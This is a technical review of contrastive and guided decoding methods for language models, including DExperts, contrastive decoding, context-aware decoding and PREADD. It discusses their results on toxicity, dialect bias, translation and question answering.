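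Crowdworkers then compared detoxified continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with unguided GPT-2's. They found the detoxified versions less toxic, but more than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt. They preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on white-aligned ones, and all the other methods also strayed further from the topic on AAE prompts. These ratings are weaker evidence than the perplexities, because Xu and colleagues say crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE.

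### How a harmless word becomes a sign of toxicity

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to spurious correlations in the labelled comments. In a decoder such as DExperts, the effect would build up in four steps.

1. Raters who don't know AAE label harmless comments in it as toxic. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words such as "gay" appear more often in the toxic pile even when every label is right.
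2. The anti-expert learns to give those words a higher probability than the expert does.
3. During generation, the ratio between the two models falls below 1 for these words, including in harmless sentences.
4. The guidance strength raises that ratio to a power.

Suppose the expert assigns "gay" a 1% probability as the next word in a friendly sentence, and the anti-expert assigns it 4%. At α = 2, DExperts multiplies the word's weight by (1/4)², or one sixteenth. The plausibility cut-off doesn't prevent this reduction.

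According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive as other tweets. In a later study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

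Another possible explanation is that any disturbance to a model does the most damage where the model is weakest, and GPT-2 already predicted AAE poorly. But the results of Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, are hard to explain this way. They trained language models on web pages after removing those that Perspective API scored as toxic. A model trained on unfiltered pages predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, yet filtering harmed predictions for that group the most. Filtering also created a gap between text about actresses and text about male actors, which the unfiltered model had predicted equally well.

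In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts for image generators in five English dialects. The text classifier NSFW-T flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32% of the same prompts in African American English (AAE). They then added random typos to the standard prompts until their numerical representations had shifted as far as those of the AAE versions. The typos changed the rate by only 0.03 percentage points, so the classifier was responding to features of the dialect rather than to unfamiliar text in general. Indian English also hardly changed the rate.

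The same study retrained the classifier on different mixtures of dialects. With standard English only, the share of harmless prompts flagged differed between standard English and the other dialects by an average of 11.5 points. The difference fell below 0.2 points when 1% of the training data was in other dialects, and disappeared with equal amounts of all six varieties. This fits Krause and colleagues' explanation that features equally common under both labels cancel. A guide they trained on film reviews could make other kinds of text more positive without turning them into film reviews, because film vocabulary was common in both good and bad reviews. Dialect and identity words would also cancel if they were equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments.

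### What automatic toxicity scores miss

If a toxicity classifier has the same bias as the guide, a model that stops mentioning gay people will get a better score, even if none of the lost sentences was toxic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities, and they added human ratings for this reason. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than they judged GPT-2 less toxic, by 10 percentage points, and found the two equally fluent. This confirms some benefit. It looks much smaller than the fall from 52% to 13% in the automatic results, but the two figures measure different things. The human comparison also did not separate prompts by dialect or group.

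Welbl and colleagues examined the gap between automatic and human ratings. They combined PPLM with filtered training data and an output filter. This reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one continuation rated toxic from 44% to 1%. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But when Perspective API still scored a continuation above 0.75 after strong detoxification, they usually judged it harmless.

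Many of the continuations wrongly flagged as toxic mentioned minorities. In the original model, 4.1% of flagged continuations contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% in the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be harmless, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. As real toxicity becomes rarer, the classifier's mistakes make up more of what it flags, so pushing the score lower may mainly remove harmless text.

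Automatic scores can also create an apparent difference between dialects. Welbl and colleagues used the original model and the most strictly filtered one to continue tweets in both dialects. The automatic figures are the share of tweets for which at least one of 25 continuations was rated toxic. The human figures are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Automatic, AAE | Automatic, white-aligned | Human, AAE | Human, white-aligned |
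|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Prompts in African American English led to more toxicity by the automatic measure, both before and after filtering, but human raters saw no clear difference. With 100 samples per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, a modest difference could still exist.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of suppression, because it may hardly change even when text about a group vanishes from the output. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts text about a group at a rate of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on such a text of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n. If the filter accepts only one in a hundred million such texts, the limit for a 100-token text is 0.18, or a rise in perplexity of about 20%. A large gap in perplexity, like the one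 Xu and colleagues found, is therefore good evidence of suppression, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

Ratings of general quality can miss the problem too. Raters found that Welbl and colleagues' detoxified models produced text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the original model's.

Much of the field has relied on the same classifier, Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then need a different classifier to test new methods, and its scores won't be directly comparable with the published ones.

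### Newer models and written descriptions

Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison on newer language models or on guidance from a written description. They predicted that steering with prompts would show the same bias, but did not test this. Later work on subtracting descriptions of toxic text, such as PREADD, has to be read with this lack of testing in mind.

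Newer models still handle AAE less well than standard English, even without guidance. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) measured a perplexity of 17.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on reasoning questions in AAE and 9.4 on the same questions in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they favoured standard English continuations even after text in AAE. Shifting the models' internal activations toward the dialect helped about twice as much as the best alternative. The alternatives included context-aware decoding, which contrasts predictions made with and without the preceding text.

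The associations a description would draw on may also have changed unevenly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 portrayed African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. If the same is true of guidance, a description of toxic text might now do less harm to sentences that mention a minority than to sentences in its dialect. The paired tweets could test this guess.

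The closest thing to a recent test of described guidance is on images. Kim and colleagues ran their dialect prompts through Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a filter that subtracts a written list of unsafe content. They counted a harmless picture as over-censored if its match to the standard English prompt fell sharply. SLD over-censored about 1% of pictures from standard English prompts and no more than 0.9% for any dialect. PromptGuard, which adds a trained safety prompt to the user's text, over-censored 20% of the standard English pictures and between 40% and 50% of the dialect ones.

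SLD was less even across dialects on harmful prompts. For prompts that produced harmful pictures without a filter, one image classifier still flagged 66% of the pictures SLD produced from standard English prompts, but 54% of those from Jamaican English prompts. With a second classifier, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suspect that the unevenness comes from the component that converts prompts into numbers, which both filters share.

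The Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) result is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over easily to text. A picture of an unmade bed looks the same whichever dialect the prompt was in, so subtracting unsafe imagery can't remove the dialect. When a language model replies in African American English (AAE), the dialect is part of the output, so subtraction could remove it. The SLD test also didn't compare prompts about different groups of people.

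If described guidance suppresses minority dialects or identities, it will be harder to repair than a trained decoder. Developers can relabel or rebalance the comments used to train an anti-expert. With a written description, the associations are inside the model, so an operator can only reword the description, lower the strength or retrain the model. Retraining carries a risk too, because filtering toxic pages out of the training data made Welbl and colleagues' model slightly worse at recognising toxicity. They warn that this could weaken methods that rely on the model itself to detect toxicity.

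## Contrastive decoding between a strong and a weak language model

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gets a useful contrast from two ordinary language models of different sizes, with no further training and no description of what to avoid. DExperts, by comparison, needs two models trained on labelled comments. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so whatever the small model favours more strongly than the large one is a rough guide to these faults. Methods that do use descriptions have borrowed the plausibility cut-off, which contrastive decoding uses to prevent nonsense.

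### How the method chooses a token

At each step, both models assign a probability to every token. A token's score is

log P(strong) − log P(weak)

but only if the strong model gives it a probability of at least α times that of its most likely token. The program discards all other tokens. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1 and search for the continuation with the highest total score instead of drawing tokens at random.

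Contrastive decoding is the limiting case of guidance. With the weak model as the baseline, the usual guidance formula is weak + s × (strong − weak), and as s grows, the token ranking depends increasingly on the difference alone. Only the cut-off then stops the program from choosing a token to which the strong model gives a very low probability.

In an example from the paper, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The right continuation is the year "1961", but the strong model gives it a probability of only 10%. The other numbers in this table are invented.

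| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hawaii" | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| "1961" | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| nonsense | 0.0001% | 0.000001% | 100 |

Choosing the most likely token would repeat "Hawaii". The contrast ranks "1961" well above "Hawaii", but the nonsense token higher still. With α = 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 4%, so the nonsense token is excluded and "1961" is chosen. In the real example, the highest score went to "NetMessage", which had a probability of 3 in a billion under the strong model and far less under the weak one.

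The cut-off also helps when both models confidently predict the same token. The models write "unicorn" as two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its contrastive score is almost zero, and many bad continuations would score higher without the cut-off. The cut-off removes them, leaving "orn" as the only candidate.

Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL without the cut-off, so tokens were chosen only by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. The score for variety still improved, from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0, because random tokens rarely repeat. A milder contrast should do less damage.

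With the cut-off in place, raters picked the contrastive text as more coherent 2.6 times as often as they picked text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens. They picked the contrastive text as more fluent only 1.4 times as often, and for stories written by GPT-2 XL they picked nucleus sampling as more fluent more often (49% against 40%).

For contrastive decoding to work, the weak model has to fail in the same ways as the strong one. The smallest model in the same family worked best as the weak model. Using a trigram model instead, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73. The method also failed on summarisation. A small model trained to summarise already produces good summaries, and subtracting its predictions made the strong model's summaries worse.

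Later work also applies the cut-off to contrasts between prompts. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) applies it, with the same α of 0.1, to a rival method whose negative prompt is "OUTPUT ERROR".

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, prove that contrastive decoding can amount to guessing what a much larger model would predict. They use a version with adjustable strength, written in logits:

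guided = strong − (1/T) × weak

T is the weak model's temperature, and a larger T means a weaker contrast. The proof assumes that T is greater than 1 and that each token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The guided logits then equal those of a hypothetical model, multiplied by 1 − 1/T. That model's size is

(strong size^T / weak size)^(1/(T − 1))

Extending each line past the strong model by 1/(T − 1) of the gap between the two models gives strong + (strong − weak)/(T − 1). Multiplying this by 1 − 1/T gives strong − weak/T, which is the formula above. The multiplication spreads probability more evenly across tokens but does not change their order.

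Chang and colleagues used a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, or weights. For that pair, the theorem implies these sizes:

| T | Strength s, with the weak model as baseline | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 billion parameters |
| 4 | 1.3 | 32 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 680 billion |
| 1.33 | 4 | about 7 quadrillion |

The theorem explains why a large size gap between the models helps, since extrapolation is more reliable when the two points are farther apart. It also explains why both models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different text, the contrast would exaggerate the differences in that text as well as the difference in ability.

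The assumption that logits follow straight lines is doubtful. If they did, the token with the fastest-rising logit would eventually take nearly all the probability, however unlikely it was at first. The best T also differs from task to task, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that the assumption often fails. The theorem does not cover the original experiments, which used a T of 0.5 or 1. At T = 1, the hypothetical model would be infinitely large.

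### When the obvious answer loses

Chang and colleagues call the resulting failure "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but only the strong one gives much to "Invertebrates", which is a rare word and a worse answer, since many invertebrates cannot fly. The contrast puts "Invertebrates" first. Invented numbers show why the cut-off doesn't prevent this:

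| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bees" | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| "Invertebrates" | 10% | 1% | 10 |

The probability of "Invertebrates" is well above the 4% threshold. Raising α above 0.25 would remove it, but would also remove "1961" from the earlier table, which has the same two probabilities. A strict cut-off also makes the text less varied because it leaves few tokens to choose from. Weakening the contrast restores the correct answer "Bees", but weakening it slightly further also restores the wrong answer "Hawaii". With these numbers, only a T between about 2.5 and 2.9 produces both correct answers.

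As the model grows, the probability of one favourite, "Hawaii", falls from 60% to 40%, so a still larger model should give it less. The other favourite, "bees", becomes more probable and should remain the top choice. The remedy, asymptotic probability decoding (APD), fits a curve to each token's probability across models of several sizes and estimates the value at which it levels off. Doing this during generation would be slow, so Chang and colleagues retrain the weak model on a million lines of Wikipedia until plain subtraction gives roughly the same result.

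APD was tested on Pythia 6.9B with multiple-choice questions, using the best T for each test. Each table cell shows the perplexity of the right answer (lower is better) and the accuracy.

| Test | Strong model alone | Contrastive decoding | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38, 65.8% | 6.18, 67.1% | 5.88, 68.5% |
| SocialIQA | 8.44, 66.2% | 7.60, 68.8% | 7.38, 69.1% |
| ARC | 4.43, 69.2% | 4.38, 69.9% | 4.31, 69.8% |
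| QASC, question only | 8.13, 62.1% | 7.74, 63.3% | 7.77, 63.2% |
| QASC, with relevant facts | 5.70, 85.6% | 5.69, 86.2% | 5.02, 87.4% |

The QASC rows are the best evidence for the diagnosis. Supplying the facts makes the questions easier, and contrastive decoding then barely improves perplexity, while APD improves it a good deal. But contrastive decoding never did worse than the strong model alone, so with a well-chosen T the blindness reduced its benefit but did not eliminate it.

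In longer text generated by OPT-6.7B at one sampling setting, APD lowered the share of named people, places and things that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages, from 36.0% to 32.3%. But severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%.

A recent case shows the same weakness within a single model. Yu and colleagues subtract the output of an early pass from that of the last in looped language models, which run their data through the same layers many times. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a model called Huginn from 33.2% to 36.6%. It corrected 1.49 answers for every one it made wrong, which implies that roughly 10% of the problems went from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong.

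In one answer that the contrast spoiled, the model gave 43 × 3 as 1,293 instead of 129. After the "1", both passes ranked "2" first, but the early pass was slightly more confident of it, so the subtraction moved a comma into first place. The cut-off was active but did not exclude the comma. The contrast changed the model's choice on 0.8% of easy tokens and 8.8% of hard ones, but easy tokens are about eight times as common, so they account for over 40% of all the changes. Most of the changes on easy tokens are probably harmless or useful, since applying the contrast to those tokens alone still raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

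*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reported much worse results from contrasting a model's own layers. It tested 24 settings on 400 questions that models had answered confidently, 200 wrongly and 200 correctly. No setting gave a meaningful net gain. One setting on Mistral-7B corrected 3.5% of the wrong answers but lost 11.5% of the right ones. On Qwen-8B, one form of strong subtraction preserved only 1% of the right answers.

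### Contrast with and without a passage

The two predictions can also come from one model that answers a question with and without a relevant passage. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call this context-aware decoding:

guided = (1 + w) × with passage − w × without passage

Context-aware decoding uses Ho and Salimans's classifier-free guidance formula with a passage in place of the class label. It is designed to stop models from ignoring a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. For example, when LLaMA was given a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, it still answered that Argentina had won two.

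The method helps a great deal with such conflicts. On NQ-Swap, a test whose passages contain deliberately altered answers, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time with the method and 9.6% without it. But on the unaltered passages, the method lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5 had been trained on those questions. The drop fits the pattern of obvious blindness, because a model that can answer without the passage gives the right answer a high probability whether or not it sees the passage.

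Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, measured these losses and named them "neutral regression". The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the passage contains | No passage | With passage | With contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer, restated | 58.4% | 77.6% | 60.4% |
| A plausible wrong answer | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% |
| Help with a question the model had failed | 3.0% | 51.9% | 53.1% |

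When the passage restated the right answer, contrast removed most of the benefit of reading it. Asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, the model answered Michael Gambon both with and without a passage that named him, but the contrast produced Richard Harris. When the passage was misleading, contrast increased its influence on the answer. These scores require an exact match with the expected wording, which somewhat overstates the loss in accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, contrast still lowered accuracy from 90% to 76% in the first row and from 51% to 33% in the second.

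Tao and Agrawal respond by choosing between the predictions made with and without the passage. Their program uses the prediction made without the passage if it is confident and the two are similar. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the passage if that one is confident, and it uses contrast for the remaining 1–2% of tokens. In a small test, removing the contrast made almost no difference.

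*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.7% for sampling a second answer. One passage mentioned a basketball team's "two longest winning streaks", the longest of which was 111 games. When asked how many games in a row the team had won, the model correctly answered 111 without contrast but answered "two" with it.

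When the passage contained the model's correct answer, contrast spoiled 15.1% of the answers the model could also give without the passage and 11.5% of those it could not. Obvious blindness would produce a difference in this direction, but the gap is small, so most of the damage must have other causes. Lee and colleagues filtered out unlikely tokens only after applying the contrast, so a plausibility cut-off might have prevented some of the errors.

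They also varied the strength and compared context-aware decoding with a contrast that relies on a written instruction. The second method keeps the passage in both inputs and subtracts the prediction the model makes when told to ignore the passage. The figures are score changes, in points, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Strength w | No passage: altered answers | No passage: ordinary | Instruction: altered answers | Instruction: ordinary |
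|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | – | – | +4.2 | −4.3 |
| 8 | – | – | −7.7 | −15.3 |

The written instruction did not harm ordinary answers at strengths up to 2, but it helped less with altered ones. At a strength of 8, it made both worse.

In the remedy from Lee and colleagues, the model first answers normally, and the program keeps the answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, the program tries up to two contrastive replacements. This gained 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. It processed 1.7 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In the same tests, Tao and Agrawal's method was safe but gained only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

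Checking whether a passage contains a short answer is unusually easy. An operator steering a model away from toxic or biased text would need a classifier or a human to decide whether the first draft was already acceptable.

### One setting for every language pair

Translation models sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the source sentence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) reduce this by running the model a second time on a randomly chosen sentence. They subtract 0.7 times each token's probability in that run from its probability given the real source. They chose 0.7 by testing one language pair, Pashto to Asturian, and then applied it to 57 others. The scores below are for the model M2M-100 and measure how many short character sequences a translation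 shares with a human one.

| Translation | Without contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Asturian to Urdu | 22.2 | 31.3 |
| Average of 29 pairs, mostly low-resource languages | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| English to French | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| Average of 4 high-resource pairs | 61.3 | 60.8 |

Among pairs with low-resource languages, which have little training text, the share of translations scoring below 10 fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Translations that score this low are usually unrelated to the source or in the wrong language. The high-resource pairs had almost no such failures without the contrast, so it could only disturb good translations, and all four pairs scored slightly lower.

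This happened even though the method subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms, which makes it less prone to the failures described above. The difference between two tiny probabilities is also tiny, so the subtraction doesn't favour nonsense. On the invented numbers in the earlier tables, subtracting 0.7 times the weak model's probability picks both "1961" and "Bees". Chang and colleagues also found that APD worked better when they fitted its curves to probabilities than to logits.

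The contrast with a random sentence corrected one fault but made another more common. Across 57,684 translations, the number that came out in English by mistake rose from 260 to 375. Sennrich and colleagues then added a second contrast, against the model's predictions when it was told to write in English or in the source language, and the number fell to 88.

They also tried the language contrast on Llama 2 chat models, subtracting the prediction for a prompt that asked for English instead of German. The average score rose from 52.3 to 52.9 at a strength of 0.5, then fell to 51.5 at 0.9. To address the losses on high-resource pairs, they suggest adjusting the contrast for each language pair or turning it off.

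## PREADD: subtracting a written description of toxic or biased text

A large sample of the web contains a lot of abusive text, so a model trained on it can produce the unwanted prediction itself, without a weaker model or a trained anti-expert. An operator puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" before the prompt, and the words that become more probable are roughly the ones to avoid.

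### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, turned this idea into a rule that only ever lowers a token's weight. For each token they compute

Δ = P(without description) − P(with description)

If Δ is zero or positive, the token keeps its weight. If Δ is negative, the description has made the token likelier, and the program multiplies its weight by

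e^(λΔ)

where λ is the guidance strength. A word that rises from 10% to 15% under the description has a Δ of −0.05, so at λ = 10 it keeps 61% of its weight. No token keeps less than 1%. With several descriptions at once, the rule uses whichever one raises the token most.

PREADD asks for bad text and then steers away from it because telling a model "The following text is not racist" doesn't work well. People rarely write that phrase before text unrelated to racism, so it makes text connected with racism more likely. Language models of that period also handled negation poorly.

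Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts that lead many models to write toxic text, with six descriptions covering toxicity, threats, profanity and similar traits. At λ = 10, the average rate of unwanted traits fell from 39% to 29%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed (17.5 to 17.6). At λ = 100, the rate fell to 18% and perplexity rose to 21.4. Schick and colleagues attribute this rise to the method suppressing harmless words too aggressively. At that strength, human raters still called 87% of the continuations fluent, compared with 83% without guidance, and the share they called toxic fell from 39% to 20%.

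*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) also rated self-debiasing the strongest of the methods it compared, and found that it did little harm to language modelling. But the method needs a model that can recognise the trait. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text contained each trait, GPT-2 XL's answers matched Perspective API's 73% of the time, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

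### What changes when the push has two sides

PREADD (prefix-adaptive decoding), the method of Pei and colleagues, starts from the same two predictions. They observe that ordinary prompting adds a difference d to each token's log-probability, where

d = log P(with description) − log P(without description)

Multiplying d by α gives the formula in the opening section. For a negative α, a token's weight is

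P(without) × (P(without) / P(with))^|α|

This differs from self-debiasing in two ways. Tokens that the description makes *less* likely gain weight, and the size of the push depends on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of the gap between them. An invented example, in which the description affects only two words, shows the consequences:

| | Without description | With description | PREADD, α = −1 | PREADD, α = −5 | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | Self-debiasing, λ = 100 |
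|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word made likelier | 10% | 15% | 6% | 0.3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Word made less likely | 10% | 5% | 19% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| All other words | 80% | 80% | 75% | 20% | 83% | 89% |

The probability of unrelated words stays roughly the same at α = −1, as Pei and colleagues expect, but falls by three quarters at α = −5.

The same loss occurs with other numbers. For any negative α, the weights add up to the average, under the unguided model, of the ratio P(without) / P(with) raised to the power |α|. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, implies that this total is at least 1, and that it equals 1 only when the two predictions are identical. The same is true when α is above 1. So in both ranges where people use PREADD, if the two predictions differ, a token whose probability the description doesn't change loses probability when the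 program rescales the weights to sum to 1. Such tokens keep their proportions to one another ("the" stays as common relative to "and"). When α is negative, the probability they lose goes to tokens that the description made less likely.

Self-debiasing, by contrast, never raises a weight, so the total is at most 1 and rescaling never lowers the probability of tokens whose weights were unchanged. But it works poorly on rare words. If the description raises a slur's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, PREADD at α = −1 cuts the slur's weight to a tenth, whereas self-debiasing at λ = 100 reduces it by only 9%.

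Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, combined the one-sided rule with ratios. If the description makes a token more likely, the formula at their milder setting multiplies that token's weight by (P(without) / P(with))^24. All other weights stay unchanged. They compared this method with the two earlier ones on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan. Each cell gives the replies' average toxicity score, from 0 to 1, and their perplexity under the unguided model.

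| Method | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.288, 13.5 | 0.264, 22.9 | 0.269, 19.8 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251, 15.5 | 0.230, 27.7 | 0.253, 22.5 |
| PREADD, α = −1.5 | 0.208, 12.7 | 0.183, 32.4 | 0.190, 23.1 |
| One-sided ratios | 0.201, 11.1 | 0.170, 22.9 | 0.193, 19.7 |

(The paper writes PREADD's strength as 0.6, which works out at α = −1.5 on Pei and colleagues' scale.)

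PREADD cut toxicity by 28% to 31% when another group tested it. The one-sided version did about as well or slightly better on toxicity without raising perplexity, which suggests that much of PREADD's loss of fluency comes from the tokens whose probability it raises. But being one-sided isn't enough to preserve fluency, because self-debiasing is also one-sided and raised perplexity on all three models. This is probably because a rule based on probability gaps acts mostly on common words, and removing common words makes text more surprising. The comparison also used self-debiasing at λ = 10, the weakest setting in the original paper.

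### Results at α = −1

Pei and colleagues tested OPT-6.7B on two sets of prompts from a public collection, 1,000 chosen at random and the 1,000 most toxic. The model generated 32 tokens after each prompt. The description was a sentence saying that the following text "perpetuates negative stereotypes, is threatening or sexually explicit, or contains profane language". A second version of PREADD replaced this description with a toxic sentence, picked from a bank of 1,000 for its similarity to the prompt.

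Relevance in the next table is the similarity between prompt and continuation, measured with a sentence-embedding model. FUDGE is an earlier method that adjusts token probabilities with a trained classifier. Its perplexity isn't comparable with the other methods' because it samples only from the 100 most likely tokens.

| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Relevance, toxic prompts |
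|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.152 | 0.375 | 62.9 | 0.272 |
| Instruction not to be toxic | 0.200 | 0.441 | 66.3 | 0.282 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 26.6 | 0.292 |
| PREADD, written description | 0.134 | 0.299 | 69.1 | 0.253 |
| PREADD, toxic example | 0.122 | 0.326 | 75.5 | 0.250 |

On the toxic prompts, subtracting the description lowered toxicity by a fifth and raised perplexity by a tenth. Adding "not" to the description and using the result as an ordinary instruction raised toxicity by almost a fifth, as expected from Schick and colleagues' argument about negation.

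Human workers labelled 400 continuations from the unguided model and 400 from PREADD. With PREADD, the share they called toxic fell from 56.0% to 43.8%. The share called fluent fell from 61.5% to 56.5%, and the share called relevant rose from 55.5% to 60.0%, but neither change was statistically significant.

An earlier, smaller comparison in an appendix to the paper was less favourable. Workers saw 100 pairs of continuations, each pair side by side.

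| | Less toxic | More fluent | More relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided better | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| PREADD better | 43% | 32% | 31% |
| No preference | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Pei and colleagues later judged this side-by-side design flawed, because it penalised a continuation for being slightly less fluent even when both were acceptable. That objection is fair if the question is whether the text is good enough to use. But a side-by-side comparison is better at detecting small losses, and its results agree with the automatic measures, on which PREADD also did worse for fluency and relevance. With only 100 pairs, chance could explain any of the gaps in the side-by-side comparison, including the one in toxicity.

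### Turning up the strength

PREADD's main advantage over ordinary prompting is that its strength is adjustable, so the sweeps over α matter more than any single setting. Pei and colleagues ran a sweep for each of three tasks: reducing toxicity on the toxic prompts, reducing gender bias in pronoun choice, and giving positive film reviews a negative ending. They used negative values of α for the first two tasks and positive values for the third. The bias score ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better.

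| Size of α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance | Gender bias | Reviews turned negative | Perplexity of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 62.9 | 0.272 | 0.201 | 16.8% | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.329 | 61.0 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 22.6% | 52.5 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 69.1 | 0.253 | 0.157 | 41.2% | 56.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.272 | 74.0 | 0.242 | 0.149 | 54.3% | 64.7 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 83.3 | 0.232 | 0.150 | 63.1% | 68.4 |
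| 2.5 | 0.253 | 82.3 | 0.229 | 0.153 | 61.2% | 73.1 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 96.6 | 0.218 | 0.158 | 46.6% | 88.3 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 139.0 | 0.208 | 0.164 | 41.3% | 129.8 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 198.4 | 0.202 | 0.164 | 47.8% | 194.4 |

Toxicity keeps falling through almost the whole table, but the later reductions add much more perplexity. Going from 0 to −1.5 lowers toxicity by 0.103 and raises perplexity by 11 points, while going from −3 to −5 lowers toxicity by 0.023 and raises perplexity by 102. An operator who looked only at toxicity would choose −5, where perplexity is three times that of unguided text and the text is least related to its prompt.

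Some of the improvement in toxicity scores beyond α = −1 may come from incoherent text. Nonsense rarely scores as toxic, so a low toxicity score doesn't show whether the model has become polite or stopped making sense. Pei and colleagues collected human ratings only at α = −1, so we don't know how much of the further improvement human raters would confirm.

The failure is clearer in the film reviews, because that task requires the model to write specific content. Success peaks at 63.1% at α = 2 and drops by 15 points between α = 2.5 and α = 3. At α = 5 it is close to 50%, about as expected if the classifier, which must choose positive or negative, were guessing about garbled text.

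At α = 1 the formula is the same as ordinary prompting, but success is 41.2% in this sweep and 30.7% in the paper's separate test of ordinary prompting with the same description. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is too big for chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. The peak and the collapse are too large to be explained by a discrepancy of this size, but small differences between neighbouring rows may not be.

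Pei and colleagues give a limit of about 2.5, which matches a sharp break in the review results. For toxicity, the breakdown is gradual and steepens after 3. They suggest a remedy much like the plausibility cut-off, but the sweeps sampled from the whole vocabulary. A cut-off would probably push the breakdown to higher strengths, but it wouldn't help with the gender bias results, which go wrong for a different reason.

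### Overcorrected pronouns

The bias test uses sentences about 40 occupations, cut off just before a pronoun. It measures the probability of a female pronoun relative to a male one, and bias is the distance of that probability from 50%. The description is "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." Average bias is lowest at α = −1.5 and then rises slowly.

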